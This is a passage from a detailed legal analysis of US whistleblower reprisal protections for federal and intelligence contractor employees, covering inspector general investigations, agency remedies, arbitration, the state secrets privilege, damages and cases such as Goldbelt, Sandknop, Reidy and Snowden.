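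He could also argue that an order to take him off the contract did not require Goldbelt to fire him. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the commander of a Navy weapons plant in Washington withdrew the badge of Rachel Brawner, a cook for a private company there. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to a hearing, but her employer had offered her work at another restaurant. A company with other contracts can often do the same, and if it fires a worker it could have moved, the dismissal goes further than the order required.

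Finally, he could try to show that Goldbelt had invited the order. A company that wants to remove a critic can ask a friendly contracting officer for a letter ordering the removal. If emails show that the company asked first, it is hard to argue that it removed the critic at an official's request.

It is understandable that the exception protects the company. A contractor that ignores a valid order may lose the contract, and it often cannot tell whether the order is a reprisal or a response to a real security problem. But the technician would then be unable to recover from either the company or the agency. Considering whether to discipline an official is one of the steps an agency head can take after a finding of prohibited reprisal, so a successful defense by the company might make discipline less likely too.

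A subcontractor cannot use the exception to defend a reprisal ordered by the main contractor, however strict the order is, because the main contractor is not a department official. In April 2025 DoD OIG reported that it had upheld a complaint that Honeywell had directed its subcontractor to remove a worker from a defense contract.

### How often complaints succeed

Very few complaints lead to a finding of reprisal. From April through September 2025, DoD OIG closed nine reprisal investigations and upheld the complaint in one, the Honeywell case, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The nine include complaints from service members and civil servants as well as contractor employees. For fiscal 2021, the office counted 1,680 complaints of reprisal or of restrictions on contacting Congress or an inspector general, and closed 1,676, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD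 OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*. The figures come from different years, but the gap is so large that most complaints must end without a full investigation.

Separate counts for contractors are scarce. In *The Stats Don't Lie*, written for the law firm Jackson Kelly before section 4701 was renumbered, the lawyer Lindsay Simmons reported that 54 of the 274 reprisal complaints in one period came under that section. The inspector general upheld none of the 274. Simmons took this as evidence that strong compliance programs work, but it could equally mean that investigators screened complaints too strictly. The totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

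Settlements account for some of the missing cases. In late 2017 the inspector general began offering contractor employees mediation with their employers, so that they could settle without waiting for an investigation. Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved* reports that the program had resolved 82 cases, including 36 in the previous six months, and that most involved contractor employees. For a worker who mainly wants back pay or a clean reference, a settlement may be better than a finding that arrives years later, but it leaves no public finding about the people responsible.

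Investigations take far longer than the law allows. GAO's *Opportunities Exist for DOD to Improve the Timeliness and Quality* (2017) found that the Defense Department's inspector general missed its time limits in more than 83 percent of the civilian and contractor reprisal investigations it closed in fiscal years 2013 through 2015. Contractor cases took an average of 285 days in fiscal 2015 against a goal of 180, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon. The average across all the investigations GAO examined had fallen by about 20 percent, but the improvement did not last. Military and contractor cases averaged 394 days in 2017 and 541 in 2018, according to Whistleblower Network News. The Goldbelt case took 867 days from the complaint to the final report, more than twice the longest period that section 4701 permits.

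About 29 percent of the investigative staff GAO interviewed said they had seen behavior that suggested bias by colleagues or managers in the reprisal unit. That is worrying because these staff handled the cases, but the figure measures their perceptions and does not show how many cases were wrongly decided.

Civilian agencies have their own backlogs and delays. In March 2017 GAO called for improvements in how they carried out section 4712. Delays can continue after the investigation, as in the Energy Department's recent handling of one complaint under that section. On June 23, 2026, the department's inspector general reported on Stephen Christopher's allegations about the destruction of records, and the department issued its decision on September 3, according to the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026). The decision took 72 days, and the statute allows 30.

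The number of cases has also jumped at some agencies. The Energy Department's inspector general opened 45 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025, up from five the year before, and the EPA's hotline referred 58 retaliation calls, up from nine, according to NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump*. Retaliation may have increased, more workers may be willing to complain, or the offices may have changed how they count or open cases. Whatever the cause, an inspector general with nine times as many investigations will struggle to finish them in 180 days without more staff.

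### The independence of the inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency whose own officials may have asked for the reprisal, as at Crane. Workers therefore depend on the inspector general being willing to find against the agency.

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed a large group of inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. A 2022 law required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each removal. Congress got no advance notice, and the dismissal emails cited "changing priorities". Trump described the removals as common practice, and there was some precedent. Ronald Reagan removed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981 and later brought some back. In court, the government argued that the Constitution bars Congress from restricting the President's removal power in this way.

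Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the notice law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general. She reasoned that the President could give the notice and remove them again 30 days later. On that reasoning, the law can delay an inspector general's dismissal and force the President to explain it, but cannot prevent it.

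The dismissals left many offices without a permanent head. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* found that over 70 percent of the posts requiring Senate confirmation were vacant, compared with 32 percent when Trump took office. It also found that the President's fiscal 2027 budget request would give the inspectors general of Cabinet departments an average of 12 percent less than in 2024. The cut would be 6 percent at the Defense Department and 28 percent at both Justice and the Interior, so workers with complaints under section 4712 would be more exposed to the cuts than most defense workers.

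The inspectors general are also doing less oversight as their staffs shrink, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*. Their semiannual reports have been reaching the public later, but that is weak evidence of interference, because a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 fell when the offices prepare them, and either the inspector general or the agency's leadership can cause a delay.

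The Defense Department inspector general's output has held steady so far. The office finished 16 investigations of senior officials, reprisals and restrictions between April and September 2025, and 15 in the following six months, according to DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026). (DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the department.) By then a new inspector general, Platte Moring, had replaced the acting one. For the earlier period, the office reported that the department had not tried to interfere with its independence or withhold records. In March 2026 it upheld the technician's complaint against a Navy official. These are good signs for ordinary cases, but they don't show how the office would treat a complaint that embarrassed the Secretary or the White House.

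In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes to the department's complaint system. He said the inspector general process had been "weaponized" and promised an end to frivolous complaints, anonymous complaints and repeat complainants. An accompanying memo called for quick checks on whether complaints had credible evidence, regular updates for the people involved, and tracking of people who file repeatedly. Hegseth argued that officers accused without evidence could see their careers stall for months while they waited to be cleared. This concern is fair given how long the investigations take, and faster answers would help whistleblowers too.

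Critics said the changes would discourage people from reporting misconduct, and noted that the inspector general was then investigating Hegseth over his use of the messaging app Signal to discuss military strikes. An early demand for evidence is hardest on a dismissed contractor employee. The technician at Crane could describe the shouting he had heard, but the emails that proved his case were in Navy and Goldbelt accounts, and he needed an investigation to get them.

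In June 2026 the House passed an anti-fraud bill over the objections of many Democrats, who feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general (Newhouse 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*).

A department memo cannot change the statutes. Neither a lack of documents at the outset nor a history of earlier complaints is among the three grounds for declining a complaint. An investigator under pressure to close cases could still stretch "frivolous" to cover a complaint with little evidence. The worker would then have to go to court without an inspector general's findings.

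## Orders, lawsuits and money

An inspector general who upholds a complaint can only recommend a remedy. The head of the agency has the power to order one, but the agency is a customer of the company that retaliated and sometimes employs the official who asked for the reprisal. In the Goldbelt case, the inspector general sent recommendations to the Secretary of the Navy. People at a Navy laboratory had wanted the technician gone.

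### The agency head's order

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the agency head must either deny relief or take at least one of four steps. They are the same in section 4701, as printed in the U.S. Code, and in PolicyRisk's reprint of section 4712:

- order the employer to "abate the reprisal", for example by withdrawing a bad reference;
- order it to reinstate the worker, with compensatory damages (including back pay) and lost benefits;
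- order it to pay what the worker reasonably spent on the complaint, including lawyers' fees;
- consider disciplining an official who was involved.

Because one step is enough, an agency head can accept that a reprisal took place and still award no back pay. In the Goldbelt case, however, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2026) recommended that the Navy order back pay and other damages, benefits and legal costs, and consider disciplining the official. It did not specifically mention reinstatement.

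An employer has 60 days to challenge an order in a federal court of appeals, and must obey in the meantime unless the court suspends the order. If the employer ignores it, the agency has to seek enforcement in court through the Justice Department, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*. The worker can join that case or bring one alone.

The statutes let a worker sue in trial court only after the agency denies relief or misses its deadline. Someone who lost $200,000 in pay and receives an order for $20,000 can apparently only ask the court of appeals to review it, and that court does not hold trials. A lawyer could argue that a token order denies the rest of the claim, but if that argument fails, the worker would have been better off with a full denial.

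### Agencies that gave no relief

The Defense Department has refused relief even when it did not dispute the inspector general's facts. A woman working for a subcontractor of Leidos, a large information technology company, complained to Leidos and the department that a supervisor had made sexual and racial comments to her. Leidos then left her out of the follow-on contract, and the DoD Office of Inspector General found that this was a reprisal. Ellen Lord, then the department's chief buyer, declined to act. Her spokesman said she accepted the basic facts but saw no legal basis for the recommended order, according to BloombergQuint's *No Pentagon Penalty After Defense Worker Claims Hostile Workplace*. The Ninth Circuit's later ruling against Sana Kappouta, the interpreter in Baghdad, suggests one possible reason for the refusal, that a colleague's harassment may have too little to do with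 the contract.

Michael Sandknop made television programs for the Missouri National Guard as an employee of a contractor, Bio-Medical Personnel Services. On January 27, 2014, he complained to the Guard's inspector general that its computers were too unreliable for editing video and that the Guard was giving his team work outside the contract. He was on leave by that Friday and lost his job four days later. The Defense Department's inspector general closed his reprisal complaint, then reopened it after Senators Chuck Grassley and Claire McCaskill objected. In June 2017 the office found that the company had fired him for his disclosures and recommended reinstatement and damages, but he got no decision on either.

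The Army still had not acted more than 120 days later, according to *Whistleblower Advocates Demand Accountability for Substantiated Case of Defense Contractor Whistleblower Reprisal*, an open letter from the Project On Government Oversight and six other groups. Neither the Guard nor the company ever carried out the recommendations.

More recent cases have also been slow. The inspector general upheld the complaint against Honeywell in April 2025, so the 30-day deadline had passed by the end of May. In August the Air Force was still reviewing what to do, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). The same report listed the Army's response to a case against L.C. Industries as "pending litigation", about 11 months after the inspector general released the findings in September 2024. The statute contains no exception for pending litigation, though it may be a sensible reason to wait.

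Congress's auditors reviewed 127 complaints from civilian agencies in the early years of section 4712. According to the National Law Review, inspectors general had investigated 44 of them, had upheld none by then, and had failed to forward many of their findings to the agency head, who had to decide the case. Neither statute penalizes an agency head who misses the deadline for deciding, and the worker's only recourse is then to sue the company.

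### Counting the days

The dates below assume that a worker files a reprisal complaint on March 1, 2027, and that the agency head issues no order.

| | No extension | Full 180-day extension |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general's report due | August 28, 2027 | February 24, 2028 |
| Worker can sue from | September 27, 2027 | March 25, 2028 |
| Last day to sue | September 27, 2029 | March 25, 2030 |

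In the first column, the report is due within 180 days and the worker can sue after 210 days. In the second, the report deadline includes the extension, and the worker can sue 30 days after that deadline. If the agency head denies relief earlier, the worker can sue at once and has two years from then to do so.

A worker who waits for a late report can lose the right to sue under the two-year limit. The Goldbelt technician filed on November 3, 2023. If he never agreed to an extension, his right to sue opened on May 31, 2024, and expired two years later. The report came out on March 19, 2026, which left him 73 days, and the Navy was entitled to use 30 of them. If the investigation had taken three months longer, the finding in his favor would have come after his right to sue expired. He could argue that a late denial starts a new two-year period, because the statute treats a denial and a missed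 deadline as separate triggers, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

The count starts only when the right office receives a complaint about the reprisal itself. Sandknop had reported the bad computers to the Guard's inspector general and did not realize that he needed to file a separate complaint about his dismissal with the Defense Department's inspector general. He filed it more than 15 months after losing his job, which is within today's three-year limit. James Robertson, a contractor's employee at the Department of Veterans Affairs, said he had told its inspector general that his company fired him for objecting to illegal conduct. The department later said its inspector general had not understood this as a reprisal claim. A worker should put the word "reprisal" and the number of the statute in the first paragraph of the complaint.

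### The suit against the contractor

The court decides the case from scratch, and either side can ask for a jury. Both the inspector general's determination and an agency order denying relief are admissible. A jury in a case like the one against Leidos would therefore hear that investigators found a reprisal and that the department refused to act on it.

That rule covers only suits under the whistleblower statute. Sandknop sued his employer and two Guard officers in 2015, at first without a lawyer. By the 2021 trial the company had gone out of business, according to POGO's *Seven-Year Contractor Whistleblower Case Meets a Sad End*, leaving only the officers as defendants. The judge excluded both inspector general reports as "highly prejudicial", and the jury found for the officers.

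Both statutes allow a suit only against the employer, even if the reprisal was a federal official's idea. A worker can try to sue the official under state law for interfering with their employment. But if the Justice Department certifies that the official was acting within the scope of the job, federal law makes the government the defendant instead, and the government has not consented to suits for interference with a contract. The claim then fails unless a judge overturns the certification.

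Under federal procurement law, contractors cannot charge the government for their legal costs in a reprisal case that ends in a finding against them. If the company wins, it may be able to recover most of those costs through the contract.

### Arbitration agreements

When Robertson joined Intratek in 2011, he had to agree to take any dispute with the company to a private arbitrator. Intratek fired him in 2015. He sued under section 4712, saying he was fired for reporting that the company's chief executive was bribing officials.

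Both contractor statutes bar waivers of the "rights and remedies" they create. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer*, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected Robertson's argument that these include a jury trial. Judge Oldham (2020) reasoned that the right is freedom from reprisal and that a trial is only a means of securing it. The Supreme Court has also told judges to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly ruled them out. A Senate draft of the waiver ban expressly mentioned arbitration agreements, but the final text does not. Oldham thought this proved nothing, since Congress might have dropped the words because they were unnecessary or because it disagreed with them.

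When Robertson asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the government agreed with him on the law. Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2022), in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, pointed out that lawyers have long used "remedy" to mean the right to sue. Section 4712 itself refers to a worker who has "exhausted" administrative remedies, and people exhaust procedures, not sums of money. The earlier Supreme Court cases Oldham relied on involved clauses that protected only "rights". The government's reading is better, because under the Fifth Circuit's view "remedies" covers the inspector general's process but not the lawsuit described in the same subsection.

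The government nevertheless advised the Court not to take the case because it knew of no other court that had ruled on the clause. The Court declined it on May 16, 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Robertson v. Intratek Computer, Inc*. The Fifth Circuit's decision therefore binds federal trial courts in its three states, and judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. Section 4701 has the same clause, so defense workers face the same risk. The bills before Congress would remove that risk by protecting the worker's choice of forum.

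Even in Texas, an arbitration agreement cannot stop a worker from complaining to an inspector general or stop the agency head from ordering relief. It affects the last stage, where an arbitrator decides the case instead of a jury, usually in private, and the loser has almost no right of appeal.

### The state secrets privilege

The government can also keep evidence out of a lawsuit by claiming that disclosing it would endanger national security. The modern form of this privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment, and their widows sued. The Air Force refused to produce the accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The families obtained it around 2000. It described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment.

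Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege. The head of the department concerned must do so personally, and a judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. A contractor facing a lawsuit can ask the agency it works for to step in and claim the privilege.

If the judge accepts the state secrets claim, the court excludes the secret evidence and the case continues without it where possible. A worker who needs that evidence to prove the reprisal will lose. Courts also dismiss cases in which the defendant needs the secret evidence for a valid defense. That is a particular danger under the whistleblower statutes, because they put so much of the burden of proof on the company. If the company's proof is classified, the judge may dismiss the case, even though that burden was meant to help the worker.

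Sibel Edmonds worked for the FBI as a contract translator until 2002, when the bureau ended her contract after she reported security lapses and poor work in her unit. She sued the Justice Department. Attorney General John Ashcroft claimed the state secrets privilege, and in 2004 a federal judge dismissed her suit without deciding whether the FBI had retaliated. Six months later the department's inspector general published a summary concluding that her allegations had been at least a contributing factor in the FBI's decision. The investigators could examine that question because they had clearances and could read the files, which the privilege had kept out of the lawsuit.

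Many cases about classified work don't have to go this way. An engineer on a secret missile can often prove a reprisal with her managers' emails, the dates and the fact that she reported a failed test, without revealing what the test measured. Her lawyer should plan the case around unclassified evidence from the start. The agency's process matters more to workers like her, because an agency head with the right clearances can read the whole file before ordering relief.

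### What a worker can recover

A company ordered to reinstate a worker can only put the worker back on its payroll. The government controls entry to its sites and programs, and neither statute requires it to let the worker back in. If the Navy kept the technician at Crane out of its laboratory, Goldbelt could give him his title and salary but not his work. A worker who has lost a security clearance must challenge that loss separately. The contract may also have ended or passed to another company by the time reinstatement is ordered.

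Compensatory damages cover lost pay, and juries have also awarded them for emotional distress. Exemplary damages, which punish the employer, appear only in the statute's paragraph on enforcing an agency's order. A company can therefore avoid them by obeying the order, and it doesn't risk them if the agency issues no order. A worker could argue that they are part of the "other relief available under this section" that a jury can award, but their placement in that one paragraph suggests that Congress meant to limit them to enforcement cases.

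Three verdicts show how much the money can vary.

Bruce Casias, a Raytheon engineer who worked on ground stations for GPS satellites, said the company had told him to give the Air Force false test results and then demoted him for reporting it. He left for a job with lower pay and rank, and suffered depression and a divorce. A jury awarded him $43,000 in back pay and $1 million for his other losses. The trial judge struck out the back pay because the demotion had not cost him any wages. The Tenth Circuit upheld the $1 million in *Casias v. Raytheon Company* (2022), and Casias later said Raytheon had paid it, according to Bloomberg News' *Raytheon Wires $1 Million to Whistleblower Over Fake GPS Test Results*. A worker who resigns after a demotion may therefore find it hard to recover the salary they gave up.

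In the underbidding case against the contractor ManTech, a jury gave Kevin and Muge Cody $500,000 and $300,000 for emotional distress.

David Lillie, another ManTech employee, won about $1.5 million in 2019. He had raised concerns at work, and the company furloughed and then discharged him. The jury awarded about $522,000 for past pay, $340,000 for future pay and $644,000 for distress, according to the law firm Proskauer.

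These cases are a poor guide to the average because workers won them at trial, and companies have good reason to settle the strongest claims quietly.

### The False Claims Act and state law

In *Lillie v. ManTech Int'l. Corp*, Lillie won in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California under the defense statute, the False Claims Act and California's whistleblower law. A lawyer will normally look for claims under all three.

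| | Sections 4701 and 4712 | False Claims Act, 31 U.S.C. 3730(h) | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected acts | Reports of five kinds of misconduct to listed recipients | Lawful steps toward a fraud suit, and other efforts to stop fraud on the government | Varies; often reporting a crime or refusing to commit one |
| Disclosures about intelligence work | Excluded | Covered | Usually covered |
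| First step | Inspector general's complaint | Lawsuit | Usually a lawsuit |
| Link to the dismissal | Contributing factor | Decisive cause, in many courts | Varies |
| Back pay | Single | Double, with interest | Usually single |
| Punitive damages | Only if the employer defies an agency order | No | In many states |
| Time limit | Three years to complain, then two to sue | Three years | Varies; one year under Virginia's 2020 statute |

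A False Claims Act claim is worth more than the defense claim if the worker's report was about money. *Raytheon Whistleblower Obtains $1M in Special Damages*, by Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers, recommends bringing both claims together to get double back pay. But a worker cannot collect the same lost wages separately under each law.

State law is the usual route to punitive damages. Paul Blakeslee reported that a manager at an Army contractor was overbilling for maintenance on military bases, and an Alaska jury later awarded him $3.5 million, including $2.5 million in punitive damages (The Employment Law Group, *Federal Jury Awards Whistleblower $3.5 Million in Alaska Retaliation Case*). The punitive damages very probably rested on Alaska law, since neither federal statute allows them in an ordinary suit.

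Because the deadlines differ, a worker who pursues her claims one at a time can let one expire. Suppose a company in Virginia fires an engineer on February 1, 2027, and she files her complaint with the inspector general on March 1. Her claim under the Virginia statute expires on February 1, 2028. If she refuses an extension, she can sue from September 27, 2027, and bring all her claims together. If she agrees to the full extension, she must wait until March 25, 2028, after the state claim has expired. She could file the state claim first and ask the judge to put it on hold, but if that court rules before the inspector general does, the inspector general may drop her complaint as already addressed. A simpler solution is to agree to the extension only if the company promises in writing not to count the delay against her.

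### An estimate for one worker

Suppose this engineer earned $150,000 a year and had reported false invoices on an Army contract. She is out of work for a year, then takes a job at $110,000. The jury reaches its verdict on February 1, 2030, three years after her dismissal. Her lost pay is $150,000 for the first year and $40,000 for each of the next two, because courts generally subtract what a worker earns elsewhere. The judge decides that reinstatement is impractical and instead awards two more years of the $40,000 shortfall. The jury adds $100,000 for distress, an assumed figure well below the awards above.

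| | Section 4701 alone | With the False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|
| Back pay to the verdict | $230,000 | $460,000 |
| Two more years of lower pay | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Emotional distress | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total before interest | $410,000 | $640,000 |

If she wins, the company should also have to pay her reasonable legal fees, but if she loses, she gets nothing and may owe her own lawyer. If she has a 40 percent chance of winning, the section 4701 claim is worth about $164,000 to her on average. The doubled back pay adds some value, but less than it appears to in the table, because in many courts she would have to prove that her report was the decisive cause of the dismissal. She would also owe income tax on nearly all of the award. If the company offered her $150,000 in the first few months, she would have good reason to take it.

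## Intelligence contractors and security clearances

An employee of an Army contractor who is fired for whistleblowing can sue the company and have a jury hear the case. Section 3234(c) forbids the same reprisal against an analyst whom a contractor has placed at the NSA, but it gives her no right to sue.

### What section 3234(c) forbids

Sections 4701 and 4712 bar employers from discharging, demoting or "otherwise" discriminating against a worker, while section 3234 has a broad list of forbidden actions. The list covers discipline, transfers, performance evaluations, pay, some training decisions and "any other significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions". It also covers threats and failures to act, such as withholding a promotion. The ban applies to the company's managers and, since 2022, to agency officials with power over the worker's job, including the power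 to recommend a dismissal.

Section 3234(c) has the same exception for nondiscretionary directives as the defense statute, and it fits badly with the 2022 change, which extended the ban on reprisals to officials. If an NSA official with the necessary authority orders a company to fire an analyst who reported him, the exception means that the firing is not prohibited, which could excuse the official as well as the company. But Congress is unlikely to have meant to lift the ban whenever an official issued a binding order. The better reading is that the exception excuses only the company.

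A separate 2014 provision removes protection from people an agency dismisses under certain special powers, such as the CIA director's power to fire staff in the national interest. Those powers apply to government employees, so they should rarely affect a contractor's staff.

The U.S. Code covers enforcement in one sentence, under which the President "shall provide for the enforcement of this section", following the civil servants' system as closely as possible. That system includes an independent investigating agency, a hearing board and a court of appeals. A President cannot give a court new powers, so in practice enforcement has used the civil servants' rules of proof but not the judges who hear their cases.

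### How a complaint moves through the agencies

The procedure comes from Presidential Policy Directive 19, the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012). It required each intelligence agency to set up a review process in which the agency's inspector general investigates and may recommend a remedy. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but can reject it.

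The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's implementing directive, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection* (2016), protects contractors' employees only against reprisals involving their security clearances. It predates the 2018 law that protected contractor employees from dismissal. The office's web page *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists the directive among current policies, all of which are under review, according to the page.

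A worker who loses at the agency can ask for an external review panel, which Congress wrote into law in section 3236 in December 2019. The panel has three members: the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who works in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and two inspectors general from a list of eleven departments and agencies. An inspector general cannot sit on a case about their own agency's decision. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *External Review Panel Procedures* (2020) expressly cover contractor employees and require a computer to pick the other two members at random.

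Suppose an analyst receives the NSA inspector general's final decision against her on March 1, 2027. The dates below assume that every office takes the full time allowed, that the Intelligence Community Inspector General asks for the NSA's records on the day her request arrives, and that the panel starts on the day she learns it will meet.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| She requests a panel | 60 days | April 30, 2027 |
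| The NSA's inspector general hands over the records | 30 days | May 30, 2027 |
| The Intelligence Community Inspector General decides whether to convene a panel | 90 days from a complete record | August 28, 2027 |
| She learns the decision | 14 days | September 11, 2027 |
| The panel finishes its review | 270 days | June 7, 2028 |
| The agency head responds to any recommendation | 90 days | September 5, 2028 |

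She would wait 18 months after the NSA's decision, and longer if the records came late. Neither section 3234 nor the directive sets a deadline for the first stage, the agency's own review. The panel's procedures require a final agency decision before she can apply, so an agency can keep her from ever reaching a panel by not finishing its review. Section 4701 solves this problem for defense workers by letting them sue after 210 days.

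The employee also has no right to a panel. *What Are My IC Protections?*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's guidance for whistleblowers, leaves the decision to convene one to the "sole discretion" of the Intelligence Community Inspector General. Her request has to point to a serious mistake of fact or law, evidence she could not have produced earlier, or basic unfairness. A panel can decide the case from the file without hearing witnesses. It upholds the agency's decision unless one of those grounds would justify a different result, while a jury under section 4701 decides the case afresh.

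The rules of proof are the only part of the process that matches the defense statute. The analyst must show that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the action taken against them, and the other side must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

### What a panel can recommend

Under section 3236 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), a panel may recommend that an agency return an "employee or former employee" to the position they would have held without the reprisal. "In any other case" it may recommend whatever it considers appropriate. A contractor's analyst probably falls under the second provision, because section 3234 uses "employee" for the agency's own staff and "contractor employee" for people who work for contractors. The panel could then recommend almost anything, including that the agency press the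 company to rehire her.

The recommendation goes to the agency head, who must consider it and report what they did. If they don't report, the Director of National Intelligence tells the President. None of these officials employs the whistleblower, and section 3236 doesn't authorize them to order a company to rehire someone, although section 4701 authorizes the agency head to do so.

Compensation is just as uncertain. The 2012 directive allows back pay, damages and lawyers' fees "to the extent authorized by law", and names the Back Pay Act, which covers federal employees. An agency lawyer could well conclude that no law authorizes the NSA to pay lost wages to a private company's employee. The agency might find another way, such as asking the company to pay and settling the cost through the contract, but the analyst could not require it to.

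In *Where We Stand on President Obama's "Policy Directive" on National Security Whistleblowers*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, Orr objects that agencies decide cases about their own retaliation "without external review". That overstates the problem, because the directive created the panel to provide external review, but he is right that the agency has the last word.

### The panels' record

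Few panels seem to meet, and the waiting list is long.

| | October 2024 to March 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | 10 | 5 |
| Requests closed | 3 | 3 |
| Requests still under assessment at the end | 27 | 28 |
| Panels | No decisions issued | One open, still without its members |

The first column comes from the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025) and the second from the same office's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The 2025 report also records that the office sent one case back to the agency's inspector general for more work. At three closures every six months, the office would need more than four years to clear 28 requests even if no more arrived. The 90-day limit on the first assessment starts only when the record is complete, so a request can wait for years without exceeding it.

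Neither report gives the number of requests from contractors' staff. The 2026 report describes one complaint by a contractor employee that the office itself investigated. The employee, who worked at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, accused two officials of retaliating for protected disclosures by cutting off the employee's computer access, recommending that the main contractor end the employee's contract, and blocking a polygraph examination. The office did not substantiate the claim. It finished six reprisal investigations in those six months and partly upheld one.

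In 2018 the Daily Beast described an unpublished review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had ruled for the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other complaints were surely weak, but weak complaints alone probably don't explain a success rate of about half a percent.

Panels can still have an effect. In 2016 one found that the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, had retaliated against an employee. The Defense Department's inspector general had investigated first and had not upheld the complaint, according to the Project On Government Oversight, and the panel overturned that finding. The NSA's director then moved to dismiss Ellard, who appealed.

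The people who run the process are dissatisfied too. In *Statement for the Record*, Christopher Fox (2026), the Intelligence Community Inspector General, told the House intelligence committee that his office cannot look directly into agencies' systems and regularly meets "delay, deter, deny" tactics. In one case, his investigators asked another agency's inspector general about any inquiries into a matter. That office replied that it knew of no relevant documents, although its own review had begun eight days earlier. Fox was asking Congress for more power, so he had reason to stress the obstruction. But the panel process depends on the same kind of cooperation, because the inspector general whose decision is under review supplies the file.

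### Whether the analyst can sue

Employees of intelligence contractors almost certainly cannot sue under section 3234. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people can sue to enforce a federal statute only if Congress meant to let them, however useful the lawsuits would be. It also treated a statute's choice of one method of enforcement as a sign that Congress did not intend others. Section 3234 leaves enforcement to the President. Congress had given defense contractors' staff a detailed right to sue ten years before it protected intelligence contractors' staff, so it knew how to create one. The 2012 directive says in its last paragraph that the directive creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

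A constitutional claim is not much better, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages suits against federal officers who retaliate against someone for their speech. Employees can still bring claims against the company under state law and the False Claims Act. An analyst who reported false billing should consider these first, because she can take such a claim to court without relying on section 3234.

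### John Reidy

John Reidy's case shows how little a contractor employee could do before 2018. Reidy worked for contractors at the CIA and helped manage its sources in Iran. In 2008 he warned of a dangerous flaw in the agency's system for communicating secretly with its sources. By his account, he learned in 2010 that the failure he had predicted had happened. Yahoo News reported in 2018 that Iran and China had penetrated the system, and it linked the breach to the deaths of CIA sources in China.

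After Reidy raised the alarm, his company moved him off his subcontract, and by November 2011 he was out of a job. His superiors cited a conflict of interest with a business he ran on the side, but Reidy called the dismissal retaliation. He complained to the CIA's inspector general and in 2014 appealed to the Intelligence Community Inspector General. No decision in his favor has become public.

The rules in force gave him almost no grounds for appeal. The 2012 directive excludes personnel actions taken before it was issued, and he lost his job 11 months before that. It also did not mention contractors' employees. The civilian contractor statute of the time had no intelligence exclusion, but it protected only reports of a "substantial violation of law", and a badly designed communications system may not violate any law.

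Someone who gave the same warning today would have a much better claim. Section 3234(c) protects reports of mismanagement and dangers to public safety, including those made as part of the job. The company would have to prove clearly that it would have fired him over the side business anyway, for example by showing that it had fired others for the same thing. Even if he won, he would depend on a panel that can only make recommendations and on an agency that would have to admit, at least internally, that it had ignored him.

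### What protection Snowden had

Edward Snowden took documents from the NSA in the spring of 2013, and newspapers began to publish them on June 5. His supporters and the government have argued since then about whether he could have safely complained through official channels.

That August, President Obama said that his 2012 directive had given intelligence workers protection and that Snowden had had other avenues. The House intelligence committee went further in 2016, saying that the laws of the time protected Snowden and that it regularly heard from contractors' staff. Officials could point to the 1998 act, which let contractor employees take an urgent concern to Congress, and to a 2010 law on the Intelligence Community Inspector General. As quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the 2010 law forbids reprisals over complaints to the inspector general by "an employee of the intelligence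 community".

The government seldom made its best argument, which was that the old defense contractor statute still applied. The amendments that added the intelligence exclusion took effect only in July 2013. Snowden worked for a company with a contract from a Defense Department agency. If he had told the department's inspector general about a violation of law related to that contract and been fired for it, the statute would have let him file a complaint and eventually sue.

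Snowden's side has good answers to most of this. Obama's directive didn't mention contractors. It also gave the agencies until July 7, 2013, to certify their review processes, and those processes applied only to later reprisals. Even an NSA employee might not have had a working procedure that spring. The 1998 act didn't ban reprisal. The 2010 law did, but it had no procedure for enforcing the ban, and a company's employee may not count as "an employee of the intelligence community". Even the defense statute might not have protected him, since a secret court had approved the collection of phone records and the company would have argued that no reasonable person could think the collection was illegal.

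The committee was right that Snowden could lawfully have complained to an inspector general or to Congress, though, as he said, no lawyer could have promised he would keep his job. The dispute has little bearing on what he did, because no whistleblower law, then or now, protects someone who gives classified documents to a newspaper. A stronger law might have persuaded him to complain internally first, though he has said that he did raise concerns with colleagues. In response to that claim, the NSA released a single email, in which he asked its lawyers whether executive orders rank above statutes.

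### Why courts leave clearances alone

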